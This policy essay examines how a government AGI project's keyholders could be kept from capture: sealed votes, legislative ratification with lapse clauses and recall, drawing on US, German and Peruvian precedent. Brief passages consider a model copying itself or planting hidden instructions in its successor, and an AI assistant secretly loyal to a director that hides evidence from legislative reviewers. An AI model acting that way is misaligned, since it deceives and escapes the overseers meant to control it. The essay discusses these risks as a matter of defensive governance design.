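| Statements made, policy discussion | −16% | −34% |
| Questions asked, policy discussion | −29% | −52% |
| Estimated chance of not dissenting, policy discussion | No clear change | +3.5% |

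All the changes are percentages of the average before November 1993. Newcomers seem to have prepared more thoroughly for the first discussion and taken fewer risks in the second. The result on dissent is the least reliable, since it was no longer statistically significant when Hansen and colleagues used 70 topics instead of 40.

Hansen and colleagues also measured influence by checking whether others later returned to the topics a member had raised. Newcomers' influence on Greenspan's remarks at the next meeting rose by 2% to 12%, depending on the measure. They conclude that the benefit of better preparation was probably at least as large as the harm from conformity, but they don't claim that interest-rate decisions improved.

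Publicity may also have moved the real debate into private meetings. Greenspan had warned that members would settle matters among themselves before the official meeting. Swank and colleagues quote a former governor, Laurence Meyer, who described a much freer exchange among the governors the day before. The heads of the regional banks weren't there. Similar private meetings at an AGI project could leave out the citizens and other outsiders whose consent is hardest to capture. But these talks probably don't explain the results for newcomers, which became stronger when Hansen and colleagues excluded every governor except Greenspan from their analysis.

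Even published votes can hide disagreement. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, compared what members of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee said with how they voted in 1989–97. According to corrected figures, voting members spoke against Chair Alan Greenspan's interest-rate proposal 11.8% of the time but voted against it only 7.5% of the time. The University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) reports that the chair's preferred change in interest rates carries over almost one for one into the committee's final decision. A long run of unanimous votes at an AGI project might likewise mean only that no keyholder wants to oppose the director.

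Applying this evidence to keyholders takes some caution, because the committee members who conformed were mostly protecting their reputations, and a keyholder who fears for their family has a much stronger reason to conform. But the findings support publishing prepared reasons and keeping the debate private. The Bank of England does something similar. Its rate-setters debate freely on one day and read out prepared statements on another, and the bank publishes transcripts only of the second day, after eight years.

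### Delayed names and sealed votes

If votes are published after a delay, a briber has to wait for proof of how a keyholder voted, and the keyholder has to trust that the reward will still come. The delay also protects keyholders from a leader who will be out of office when the names are published. But it doesn't protect them from a leader who seizes power and can open the archive immediately, so the key to the archive should be split among several courts, ideally in more than one country.

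A sealed record also has to be safe from tampering. The project can combine each vote with a long random number, put both through a one-way function, and publish the resulting short code on the day of the vote. When the courts open the record years later, anyone can put the vote and the random number through the same function and check that the code matches. Without the random number, a briber could try "yes" and "no" and see which one produced the published code.

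A keyholder who knew the random number could give it to a briber to prove how they voted. The voting device should therefore create the number and send it straight to the courts. Keyholders then have to trust the device, so auditors from outside the project should inspect it.

If each keyholder adds an ordinary digital signature to an order, anyone who sees the order can tell who consented. A threshold signature instead combines the contributions of six keyholders into one signature that looks the same whichever six took part. The project's machines can then check that enough keyholders consented without revealing who they were, although whoever runs the computer that combines the contributions may still find out.

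In 2022, the cryptographers Dan Boneh and Chelsea Komlo described a threshold signature that hides the signers from the public but lets the holder of a separate tracing key identify them. A court could hold that key and use it only in an investigation. But the signature identifies only the keyholders who signed. It doesn't distinguish a keyholder who refused from one who was ill or whose connection someone had cut, so the sealed record should also include refusals and absences.

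Another option is to publish the reasons immediately without names, so that outsiders can challenge a weak argument while it still matters. But a bribed keyholder could include an agreed phrase to prove authorship, and a language model might recognise which of nine people wrote a paragraph. One person should therefore write a single statement for the majority and another for the dissenters, without copying the keyholders' wording.

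### What rivals could learn

A government running the project may object that publishing anything about its decisions would help its rivals. Publishing the reasons is the biggest risk, since explaining why a model is too dangerous to deploy also reveals what it can do. Publishing only the result would still give rivals some information. For example, if the project announces that the keyholders have approved an internal deployment, rivals learn that a new model is ready.

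The coup report from Forethought recommends sharing information about what models can do, how developers intend them to behave and how the project uses its computing power, with a redacted version for the public. It doesn't apply this to keyholders' votes, but a similar system of tiers could work for them:

| Who is informed | What they receive | When |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The class of each decision, whether it passed, and reasons without technical detail | In monthly batches |
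| Legislators and judges with clearance | Appointed keyholders' names and votes, full reasons and dissents | Within a day, or within hours for urgent decisions |
| Independent auditors | All of this, plus the safety case and the logs showing what the project then did | Continuously |
| The public | Appointed keyholders' names and votes | After a fixed delay |

Publishing results in monthly batches hides the exact date of a decision, and the project could hold back individual results for longer if a judge agrees. Redactions like Anthropic's in METR's assessment may be justified, but the director shouldn't decide what to redact, because a director with something to hide would ask for redactions too.

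The legislators should include members of the opposition, since a leader's allies have little reason to report a captured vote. But every extra person who knows the names could leak them, so designers should assume that a determined captor may eventually learn how appointed keyholders voted.

### Whether anyone can act in time

Disclosure deters a keyholder only if someone is likely to act on it. Suppose a keyholder is offered a $10 million bribe and has a 5% chance of being punished. The punishment would have to cost the keyholder more than $200 million to outweigh the bribe. If the chance is 50%, it would have to cost just over $20 million. Making punishment more likely is therefore usually more practical than making it harsher.

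The response also has to come before a leader takes control, because that leader can then pardon everyone who helped. Forethought's coup report suggests that leaders may consider seizing power only if they see a clear opportunity. If the transition to AGI takes 18 months, publishing named votes five years later does little to remove that opportunity.

Overseers have from when they learn of a vote until its effects become irreversible to respond. If the project publishes votes once a month and the legislature needs three weeks to respond, a captured vote could go unanswered for about seven weeks. That delay might be acceptable for a decision to start preparing a training run, but not for one that gives a model unrestricted internet access.

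For power decisions, the rules can provide the time by delaying an approved change until some weeks after the cleared legislators and judges receive the names and reasons. Most expansions can't wait that long, so the notice has to arrive within hours, and at least one recipient needs the authority to halt the expansion while the others investigate the vote.

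## Sending decisions to the legislature for approval

Legislators who learn how the keyholders voted can do little about a bad decision unless the project needs their approval. No AGI project has tried requiring legislative approval, so most of the evidence comes from votes on wars and national emergencies.

### Four ways to involve a legislature

Suppose six of nine keyholders agree to use a new model inside the project. With *approval before action*, the model stays locked until the legislature votes to approve its use. With a *lapse clause*, staff start using the model at once but must stop on a fixed date unless the legislature has approved by then. With *disapproval*, they start at once and continue unless the legislature votes to stop them. With *committee consent*, the model stays locked until a small group of legislative leaders agrees on behalf of the whole legislature.

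Requiring the legislature's approval before the project acts causes the longest delay, but it is safest for actions that can't be undone. A lapse clause lets urgent work begin before the vote, with the authorization expiring unless the legislature approves it. Letting decisions stand unless the legislature votes them down barely slows the project. A committee can act quickly and in secret, but anyone trying to capture it has far fewer people to win over than in the full legislature.

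In the United States, a president who favours the deployment would need very different numbers of votes:

| Procedure | If Congress never votes | Votes the president needs |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | The deployment never starts | 218 of 435 representatives and 51 of 100 senators |
| Lapse clause | It ends at the deadline | 218 representatives and 51 senators |
| Disapproval | It continues | 146 representatives or 34 senators |
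| Committee consent | It never starts | 7 members of a committee of 12 |

These figures apply if everyone votes and no senators hold up the vote with a filibuster. Fifty senators are enough if the vice president breaks the tie in the president's favour.

### Why one chamber can't veto

Disapproval is weak in the United States because of the Supreme Court case *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha, a student from Kenya, had stayed in the country after his visa ran out. An immigration judge let him remain, but the law allowed either chamber of Congress to reverse such decisions, and in 1975 the House of Representatives reversed this one.

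The Supreme Court ruled 7 to 2 that the House had no such power. When Congress changes someone's legal position, the Constitution requires both chambers to pass the same measure and present it to the president, who can veto it. The House had acted alone and presented nothing to the president.

In his dissent, Justice Byron White counted nearly 200 laws with similar vetoes. The court's reasoning also rules out a veto by a committee, or by both chambers together if the president has no chance to reject it. Congress therefore has to pass a law to stop something the president wants, then pass it again by two thirds of each chamber after the president vetoes it. If everyone votes, that takes 290 representatives and 67 senators, so a president with the support of 34 senators can prevail even if the other 501 members of Congress are opposed.

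A lapse clause avoids this problem. Congress passes one law in advance, giving the project authority that expires automatically after a limited time. The president has to persuade majorities in both chambers to extend it, while opponents can block an extension with a majority in only one.

The president can also veto a resolution that *approves* a deployment. The keyholders would then need the support of two thirds of each chamber to go ahead. Ratification by law therefore gives the president something like a key that can only block. For expansions, the usual result would be delay.

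### Clocks that presidents avoided

The best-known American lapse clause is in the War Powers Resolution, which Congress passed over President Nixon's veto in 1973. A president who sends forces into hostilities must report to Congress within 48 hours. If Congress does not authorise the operation within the next 60 days, the president must withdraw the forces. The president can take up to 30 more days if the forces need that time to withdraw safely.

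Presidents have mostly avoided triggering the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit on military action without congressional approval. They sent Congress 168 reports between 1975 and March 2017, and only one cited the provision that triggers the limit. That report concerned the *Mayaguez*, an American ship that Cambodian forces had seized, and the rescue operation was already over when the report was sent.

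Administrations have also argued that the 60-day limit didn't apply. NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999. The House had split 213–213 on whether to authorise the campaign, but the Clinton administration argued that Congress had approved it by funding it. In 2011, the Obama administration went past 60 days in Libya, arguing that the bombing didn't amount to "hostilities", partly because it put few Americans at risk. The House voted 295–123 against authorising the campaign but refused on the same day to restrict its funding, and the operation went on for another four months.

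In both cases, the executive's own lawyers decided whether the clock was running. In an AGI project, the device that unlocks the model's weights could start the clock automatically and send the legislature a signed record of the time. To avoid starting the clock, a director would then have to hide the unlocking, which is harder than relabeling it.

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 originally let the two chambers of Congress end a president's emergency powers without the president's signature. After *Chadha*, Congress amended the act to require an ordinary law, which the president can veto. Emergencies also expire after a year, but the president can renew them without Congress. For more than 45 years, presidents have kept renewing the emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979.

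Congress has passed several resolutions to end emergencies or military operations:

| Aim of the resolution | House | Senate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the emergency at the Mexican border, early 2019 | 245–182 | 59–41 | Veto; the House failed to override it, 248–181 |
| End US support for the war in Yemen, 2019 | 247–175 | 54–46 | Veto; the Senate failed to override it, 53–45 |
| End the border emergency, second attempt, late 2019 | 236–174 | 54–41 | Veto; the Senate failed to override it, 53–36 |
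| Bar hostilities against Iran without approval, 2020 | 227–186 | 55–45 | Veto; the Senate failed to override it, 49–44 |
| End the COVID-19 emergency, 2023 | 229–197 | 68–23 | President Biden signed it |

Biden had already planned to end the COVID-19 emergency a month later. In the other four cases, majorities in both chambers opposed the president and lost. If the president had needed both chambers' approval to continue, either one could have stopped him by voting no.

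Legislative leaders can tamper with deadlines too. The law would have forced a prompt House vote on ending the emergency behind President Trump's 2025 tariffs on Canada and Mexico. In March 2025, the House majority avoided that vote by adopting a rule that the remaining days of the session wouldn't count as calendar days. If the law had included a lapse clause that counted hours, avoiding the vote would have ended the emergency.

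A lapse clause doesn't help much if the legislature's first approval is too broad. Three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress authorised force against those responsible and anyone who had harboured them. The Senate voted 98–0 and the House 420–1. The text had no end date and named no country or group. By 2016, presidents had relied on it 37 times for operations in 14 countries, including the war against Islamic State, a group that had broken with al-Qaeda.

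A resolution approving "advanced AI for national security" would be just as easy to interpret too broadly. The resolution should instead name the model, the tasks it may do, the maximum number of copies and the date permission ends.

### Germany's consent to sending troops

Germany has more experience with approval before action. Its Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 1994 that the government needs the consent of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, before it sends troops on armed missions abroad. Under a 2005 law, the government must state the mission's purpose, area, duration, cost and maximum number of troops. The Bundestag can accept or reject the request but can't amend it. It can also withdraw its consent later. A request for a minor mission counts as approved after seven days unless a parliamentary group or 5% of the members ask for a full vote.

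When there is no time to wait, the government can act first. It must inform the Bundestag and promptly ask for consent, and it must end the mission if members refuse. The evacuation of Kabul in August 2021 followed this procedure. German flights began on 16 August. The Bundestag approved the mission on 25 August by 539 votes to 9, with 90 abstentions, and the evacuation ended the next day.

Very short military missions can go ahead without a vote. In February 2011, German forces flew 132 people out of Libya, and the government never asked the Bundestag for consent. The Constitutional Court accepted this in 2015 because the mission had ended before the Bundestag could have voted. In an AGI project, a few days without legislative approval could be long enough for a model to copy itself or write hidden instructions into its successor.

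The court has been stricter about misclassification. In 2003, as war approached in Iraq, the government treated surveillance flights in NATO aircraft over neighbouring Turkey as routine alliance work. The court did not rule until 2008 that the government should have asked for parliament's consent.

The Bundestag has never rejected a request, but the vote may still constrain governments, which may not ask for missions they expect it to reject. Party discipline also affects how members vote. In November 2001, Chancellor Gerhard Schröder combined the vote on joining the fight in Afghanistan with a vote of confidence in his government. He got 336 votes, two more than he needed, and some of them came from members who opposed the mission but didn't want the government to fall. An AGI project's rules should therefore require a separate vote on each decision.

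### A committee with a key to nuclear weapons

The most detailed plan for committee consent concerns nuclear weapons. Jeremy Stone (1984), in *Common Ground*, argued that a president should need a congressional committee's consent to be the first to use them in a conventional war. Stone directed the Federation of American Scientists, a group that works on the dangers of science and technology.

Stone accepted that a president must be able to answer a nuclear attack alone, because there would be only minutes to decide. A decision to use nuclear weapons first would allow more time, because no conventional war is lost in minutes and even releasing the nuclear weapons based in Western Europe would take hours. First use would also expose the United States itself to destruction, so Stone considered it a new war that only Congress could start.

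Stone's organisation drafted a bill in 1975 under which the committee would consist of the two party leaders in each chamber, plus the chair and the senior opposition member of each of the main committees on defence, foreign affairs and atomic energy. A later version left out the atomic energy committee, which Congress had abolished, leaving 12 members. A majority had to consent to a president's request, and the committee couldn't propose an attack itself. Before passing on the order, the secretary of defense or the top military officer would check with the secretary of state that the committee had voted yes.

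Although this group is small, a president couldn't capture it through party loyalty alone, even with large majorities in both chambers. Each pair consists of one legislator from each party, so each party holds six seats whoever wins the elections, and any seven votes must include at least one from each party. The final check is weaker because the president can dismiss both secretaries.

Stone argued that *Chadha* dealt with ordinary regulations, which Congress has time to overturn by passing a law, whereas a decision about nuclear war can't wait for Congress to pass one. Constitutional lawyers debated the plan in November 1985 at a conference recorded in the Federation of American Scientists' *Lawyers Debate Congressional Limits on First Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1986). Allan Ides read the plan as a ban on first use that the committee could lift, and considered it constitutional. Charles Tiefer,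 a lawyer for the House, said that *Chadha* didn't cover foreign policy powers that Congress shares with the president.

John Norton Moore objected that the plan interfered with the president's command of the armed forces and that Congress couldn't delegate this power to a committee. Stephen Carter thought that a single chamber could vote to halt a conflict, but that no smaller group could.

The Defense Department's general counsel had also objected that formal consultation with Congress would weaken NATO's ability to deter a Soviet attack. Alton Frye of the Council on Foreign Relations replied that the president was already committed to consulting the NATO allies, so there should be time to consult a few legislators as well. Frye admitted that the legislators might encourage a president instead of urging restraint. But they don't owe their jobs to the president, which makes them less prone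 to groupthink than the president's advisers.

The Los Angeles Times' *President Isn’t Empowered to Use Nukes First* argued that neither one person nor a small committee may put the whole nation at risk.

The plan looked legally weaker after 1991, when the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 against a board of nine members of Congress that could veto decisions by the authority running Washington's airports. War powers might justify an exception, but a designer shouldn't count on one.

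In the two decades after *Chadha*, Congress wrote more than 400 new legislative vetoes into law, most of them for committees. Although these vetoes are not legally binding, agencies usually respect them because the same committees influence their budgets. An AGI project that depends on annual funding might respect them too, but its director would have much less reason to if they expected to control a superintelligence before the next budget.

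Congress has never adopted Stone's idea. Stone reports that the Senate voted 68 to 10 against an earlier version, which would have required authorisation from Congress as a whole. Singh describes a 2017 bill that would have required a declaration of war expressly authorising a nuclear first strike. A Senate committee held a hearing that November but couldn't agree on any change, according to *Nuclear Weapons, the War Powers, and the Constitution*.

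### What the AI bills ask of Congress

None of the main federal AI bills would have Congress approve individual models. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, introduced in the U.S. Senate by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would create a Department of Energy testing program for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers that refused to take part would pay at least $1 million a day and couldn't release their models.

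Dean Ball, a policy analyst quoted in Reason (2025), called the bill a federal "veto point" on the future of AI. That overstates what the bill does, because developers have to join the program and hand over information but don't have to pass a test. MIRI, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, welcomed the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025).

The bill requires congressional ratification on one narrow question. If the energy secretary wants to change which models the law covers, the new definition takes effect only after Congress passes a joint resolution approving it. A law setting up an AGI project could use similar wording for deployments. But the bill defines deployment as giving people outside the developer access to a model, so its ban wouldn't cover purely internal use. The bill went to a Senate committee in September 2025, and Legisletter's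 *S. 2938* (2025) lists no later action.

The other leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would let the secretary of commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office explains that a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. Congress would receive each order and a report every six months, but wouldn't vote.

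Under the act, the stop lapses and the model can return to use unless an official intervenes. A multi-key project needs the opposite default. The act would also make these orders the only way for any federal actor to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so a law that let government keyholders halt a training run might need an exception.

In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal framework with a similar default. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that a government body would have to evaluate models before release but couldn't block them, and that companies could release a model if the evaluation missed its deadline. Under a rival proposal from Anthropic, the government could block or reverse deployments that fail its tests. Khan adds that lawmakers need to be able to develop policy themselves, since merely ratifying what companies propose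 wouldn't be democratic in spirit.

Senator Bernie Sanders has come closest to requiring Congress's approval in advance. His Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI, so a single vote would cover the whole industry. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sanders's office, describes his proposal with Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence. Other advanced AI development would pause until a new regulator had set rules and a process for reviewing models, and could then resume without another vote in Congress.

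All these bills expire when the current Congress ends. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027 and gain the power to subpoena witnesses (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). In a November letter, Senator John Hickenlooper asked the candidates for majority leader to consider a select committee on AI and a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). One candidate, Chris Van Hollen, replied with a plan for a joint committee of both chambers and mandatory independent evaluations (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Either committee could later receive an AGI project's files and prepare votes on ratification.

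A ratification law would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Hickenlooper expects Democrats to hold at most 56 Senate seats, so overriding a veto would need at least 11 Republican votes if all senators voted. A president who oversees an AGI project has an obvious reason to veto limits on it. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points to the annual defence and intelligence bills as an opportunity, because Congress has to pass them and legislators can more easily add new rules to them.

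### How many people a leader must win over

With a lapse clause, a leader who has captured six of nine keyholders still needs the votes of at least 268 legislators: 218 representatives and 50 senators, with a friendly vice president breaking the tie in the Senate. The leader can't appoint these legislators, and secretly bribing or threatening so many people would be very difficult.

Party loyalty makes it much easier for a leader to win approval. Suppose the leader's party holds 220 of the 435 House seats and the opposition always votes no. If each of the 220 independently had a 5% chance of rebelling, the leader would get the necessary 218 votes only about once in a thousand attempts. But if they decide as a group and back the leader nine times out of ten, the leader wins that often. In that case, winning over a few party leaders may be enough.

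Congress could counter this with a committee like Stone's that has no legal veto. Each chamber's rules could say that a ratification resolution comes to a vote only if seven members of an evenly divided committee of 12 recommend it. The main weakness is that a majority can usually suspend its chamber's rules, though doing so would at least serve as a public warning.

A legislature can also ratify its own loss of power. In March 1933, the German parliament voted 444–94 to let Hitler's government make laws without it. The government had already arrested the Communist members or driven them into hiding, and Nazi paramilitaries surrounded the building. The law was due to expire in 1937, but by then the members were all loyal to Hitler and renewed it. Ratification can stop a leader who still needs the legislature, but it offers little protection once that leader decides who sits there.

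A project could also collude with legislators by offering them a share of the gains. For example, it could promise new data centres and cheap AI services to the districts of members who vote yes.

Secrecy weakens the check even when legislators are honest. US presidents can limit notice of the most sensitive covert operations to eight congressional leaders. In 2003, Senator John Rockefeller, one of the few members who knew about a secret surveillance program, wrote to the vice president that he couldn't evaluate it because secrecy prevented him from consulting his staff or technical experts. A legislator under the same restrictions could hardly judge a safety case for a new model.

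Legislators can also vote on the basis of false information. In August 1964, Congress authorised force in Vietnam with only two votes against, three days after a reported attack on American ships that almost certainly never happened. Congress also depends on the executive for information about AI. In August 2026, five senators had to ask the Trump administration how it was judging the security risks of frontier models, according to *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office.

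More openness would help, but the project can't publish everything legislators need to see. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) criticise the Senate for doing much of its earlier work on AI behind closed doors. A ratification process could keep the technical evidence secret while publishing the question put to the vote, the committee's recommendation and every legislator's vote. Voters can remove legislators, so they need to know how each one voted.

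### Cleared staff and equal access to AI

Legislators need people who can check the project's claims for them. Forethought recommends bringing more technical experts into Congress and reviving its Office of Technology Assessment, which lost its funding in 1995. It also recommends making Congress's auditors better able to examine AI in national security, and letting whistleblowers in secret programs talk to Congress. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the FRONTIER Act omits the whistleblower protections in an earlier draft bill, so staff could report a danger but might lose their jobs for it.

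Human staff alone couldn't keep up with a project that has thousands of AI workers. At two minutes per page, 20 people dividing up a 10,000-page file would each need about 17 hours to read their share. A 100,000-page file would take them more than four working weeks. A director could hide a warning in a file that long and truthfully say that the legislature had received it.

Legislative staff should have AI as capable as the project's own, running on machines the director's staff can't monitor or alter. They could use it to search the file, compare the safety case with the test logs and find claims that changed between drafts. The two parties need separate access, or the majority's staff could see what the opposition was investigating.

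As with a jury, the AI assistant that legislative staff use may be the model under review, and it could hide evidence if it is secretly loyal to the director. Staff should therefore repeat their searches with a model from another developer and investigate any differences. They should support any finding that influences the vote with a document or test result that a person can check. Giving all 535 offices this access would make leaks almost certain, but a secure reading room for 40 cleared staff, half from each party, would be much easier to protect.

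### A ten-day ratification

Suppose six of nine keyholders approve an internal deployment under a lapse clause of ten days. Until the legislature approves, staff may run up to 1,000 copies of the model on ordinary research. The model may not train its successor, work on the project's security, monitor keyholders or legislators, or connect to outside networks.

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Hour 0 | The legislature's own officer confirms that the file is complete; the weights unlock and the clock starts |
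| Days 1–4 | Cleared staff from both parties test the model, check the safety case and question engineers in private |
| Day 5 | The director, an outside auditor and any keyholder who voted no answer questions at a closed hearing |
| Day 6 | An evenly divided committee makes its recommendation and publishes its reasons without technical details |
| Days 7–8 | Each chamber debates for up to five hours and votes on the same resolution, without amendments |
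| Day 9 | The president signs or vetoes the resolution |
| Hour 240 | Without a signed resolution, permission lapses and staff shut the model down |

Without the officer's check, a director could start the approval period before submitting all the documents. Fixed debate times and a ban on amendments keep a few members from delaying the vote. The president could still let the period expire by holding the bill, since the Constitution gives the president ten days, not counting Sundays, to consider it. That would end the deployment, so it wouldn't help a president who wants to use the model to seize power.

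The lapse also has to physically stop the model, and encryption can't lock a model that is already running. The project could use chips that stop working unless they receive a new signed permit, which the legislature's officer would issue only after ratification. Researchers have proposed similar chips, but the project would have to test whether its own engineers could bypass them. If it can't yet enforce both the shutdown and the limits on provisional use, it should keep the model locked until the vote.

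That would delay each new model by ten days, which would probably cost slightly less time than the 14-day waits that Lifland studied.

A leader who has captured six keyholders would get ten days of limited use from this procedure. To continue, the leader would need approval from both chambers, and an opposition majority in either one could refuse. Submitting the request during a holiday wouldn't help, because an absent legislature can't extend the permission. That timing would work very well under a disapproval procedure, where the permission continues unless the legislature votes against it.

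The leader could try to get several ten-day periods in a row by having the keyholders approve the same model again each time permission lapsed. The rules should therefore allow only one provisional period per model, and count slightly modified versions as the same model. After a lapse, the legislature would have to approve a new request before anyone could act on it.

If a cyberattack kept Congress from meeting, a lapse in approval could shut down a model defending against that attack. Staff should then return to the last model the legislature ratified.

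Legislators could manage perhaps a dozen approval votes a year. If the project sent them every change in a model's permissions, they would soon approve requests without reading them. The legislature should therefore vote on each new model and its limits, and let the keyholders decide smaller questions within those limits.

Power decisions shouldn't take effect provisionally. If new instructions changed whom the model obeys, ten days could be long enough for a leader to take control, so the old instructions should stay in force until both chambers approve the change.

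## Removing a keyholder before the term ends

When a legislature refuses to ratify a bad decision, the keyholders who made it stay in office and can make another. Recall is one way to remove them, and in some systems courts, presidents or colleagues can also do it. Harris and Harris ask how to keep the removal mechanism from being compromised, and no published AGI plan answers that in detail. The evidence below concerns governors, mayors, central bankers, judges and one AI company.

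### Five procedures

| Procedure and existing example | Who can start it | Vote needed | Time | Who fills the seat meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular recall: governor of California | Voters, by petition | A majority of those voting | 8 months in 2003, 19 months in 2020–21 | The governor stays until voters decide |
| Removal by the legislature: impeachment of a US official | The House of Representatives | A majority of the House, then two thirds of the Senate | A month for Donald Trump's second trial; often longer | The official stays until the Senate convicts |
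| Removal for cause by a court: executive board of the European Central Bank | The board or the bank's governing council | A ruling by the EU's Court of Justice | Unknown, since nobody has used it | The member stays until the court rules |
| Removal by fellow members: International Court of Justice | The other judges | All 14 of them | Unknown, since nobody has used it | The judge stays until the others agree |
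| Temporary suspension: judge on a US appeals court | The chief judge or a complainant | A majority of the court's judicial council | About six months in the case of Pauline Newman | Nobody; colleagues hear the cases |

An AGI project could speed up most of these procedures, but the number of votes each one requires would still matter. If nine keyholders copied the International Court of Justice's unanimity rule, one captured keyholder could block another's removal. If five votes were enough, a leader with five captured keyholders could remove the other four one at a time.

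Requiring six of the other eight keyholders to agree to a removal is a reasonable compromise. Six honest keyholders could then remove three captured ones. A leader would need six captured keyholders to expel anyone, and with six the leader can already force decisions. But the rule stops working once a leader has captured four, because the five honest keyholders are one vote short.

### Recall in California and Peru

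California's governor Gray Davis, a Democrat, won re-election in November 2002. Opponents gave notice of a recall in early February 2003 and began collecting signatures in late March. They needed 897,158, or 12% of the votes cast in the last election for governor. Darrell Issa, a Republican congressman who hoped to become governor, paid for much of the campaign. The state certified the petition on 23 July. On 7 October, 55% of voters chose to remove Davis. On the same ballot, voters picked Arnold Schwarzenegger from 135 candidates to replace him, and Schwarzenegger took office on 17 November.

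The campaign against Gavin Newsom took much longer. Opponents gave notice in February 2020 and could collect signatures from June. A judge extended their deadline from November to 17 March 2021 because of the pandemic. The state certified the petition on 1 July, and on 14 September 62% of voters kept Newsom in office.

Skipping the petition would not make this procedure fast, since both votes came about 11 weeks after certification. A national petition would also need nearly 19 million signatures if the threshold were 12 percent of the votes in the 2024 presidential election. *Explaining the Rise of California Gubernatorial Recall Elections, 1913-2021* notes that 19 states allow recalls of statewide officers but that the US Constitution doesn't provide for recalls at the federal level.

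California also barred the governor from running as a replacement candidate, and if the recall passed, the replacement candidate with the most votes took office. In 2021, about 7.9 million people voted to keep Newsom, while the leading replacement candidate, Larry Elder, got 3.6 million votes. If Newsom had narrowly lost, Elder would have replaced him despite getting far fewer votes. Carrillo and Spivak (2021), in *California recall process reform proposals analysis*, recommended a different kind of election for choosing the replacement.

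Peru has used recall more than any other country. Between 1997 and 2013, more than 5,000 local officials in 747 municipalities faced recall votes. The political scientist Yanina Welp found that candidates who had lost the previous election were often behind these campaigns. *The Politics of Recall Elections* (2020), a comparative book edited by Welp and Laurence Whitehead, also describes defeated rivals using recall to reopen a contest. Most countries that allow recall seldom use it, so Peru is an extreme case.

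Lima's mayor, Susana Villarán, survived a recall vote in March 2013, but voters removed many members of the city council. Luis Castañeda, a former mayor, supported the recall and won the next election. In 2019, Villarán admitted that two Brazilian construction companies had helped pay for the campaign to keep her in office. A keyholder fighting a recall would also need money, and someone who wants to buy that keyholder's vote could offer it.

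In 2015, Peru stopped holding new elections after successful recalls and let substitutes serve out the term. It also limited recall votes to one date per term. More than 200 districts held recall votes in September 2012, but only 27 did in 2017. The reform changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the drop the replacement rule caused. Still, rivals have less reason to remove an official if they can't take the seat.

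Voters can also use recall to punish a single unpopular vote. In September 2013, voters in two Colorado districts recalled their state senators, the first such recalls in the state's 137-year history. In *Recall Me Maybe?*, Siegel (2015) traces the campaign to the senators' support for gun legislation and argues that such recalls damage the legislator's role. A keyholder who refused to approve a popular AI model could also be recalled, especially if the project publishes votes by name.

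Britain limits this risk by letting voters petition to recall a member of Parliament only after the member has received a prison sentence, a conviction for false expenses claims or a long suspension from the House of Commons. If ten percent of the constituency's voters sign within six weeks, the member loses the seat and an election is held, in which the removed member can stand. Under a similar rule, voters could recall a keyholder for misconduct such as taking a bribe, but not for voting against a proposal.

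### Removing honest keyholders by mistake or on purpose

Any procedure that can remove a captured keyholder can also remove an honest one. Suppose one of nine keyholders is captured, and investigators would accuse 80% of captured keyholders and 10% of honest ones. On average, they would accuse 0.8 captured keyholders and 0.8 honest ones (10% of eight). Half of the people they accuse would be honest, even though the investigators judge most keyholders correctly.

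That calculation assumes that the investigators are impartial. A leader who controls them would accuse only dissenters. The leader wouldn't need to invent the accusations, because nine people with long careers will probably have made some mistakes in their taxes, mortgages or expenses.

A Latvian case shows how hard it is to decide quickly whether to remove an official. In February 2018, Latvia's anti-corruption bureau detained Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, the governor of the country's central bank, on suspicion of bribery. It then barred him from his duties, which also kept him from voting on the European Central Bank's governing council. A year later, the EU's Court of Justice lifted the ban because Latvia hadn't given it enough evidence. In 2023, a Latvian court convicted Rimšēvičs of taking bribes, and he appealed. A rule that protects central bankers from their governments may therefore return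 a dishonest one to office for a while.

Colleagues who can renew a suspension indefinitely can also effectively remove someone without meeting the standard for removal. In September 2023, the judges of a US appeals court suspended their colleague Pauline Newman, then 96, for a year after she refused medical tests they had ordered. Newman was known for her frequent dissents, but the judges cited her health and her refusal to cooperate. They renewed the suspension in 2024 and 2025. Whether or not the judges were right about her health, the suspensions kept her from hearing cases, though she kept her title and salary.

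### What US presidents can do to keyholders

Until 2026, many American agencies were led by commissioners whom the president could dismiss only for a serious fault. The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) ended that protection for commissioners of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. President Trump had fired the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025 because keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. According to ABA Journal, the dismissals were part of a wider campaign to replace perceived liberals at independent agencies with loyalists.

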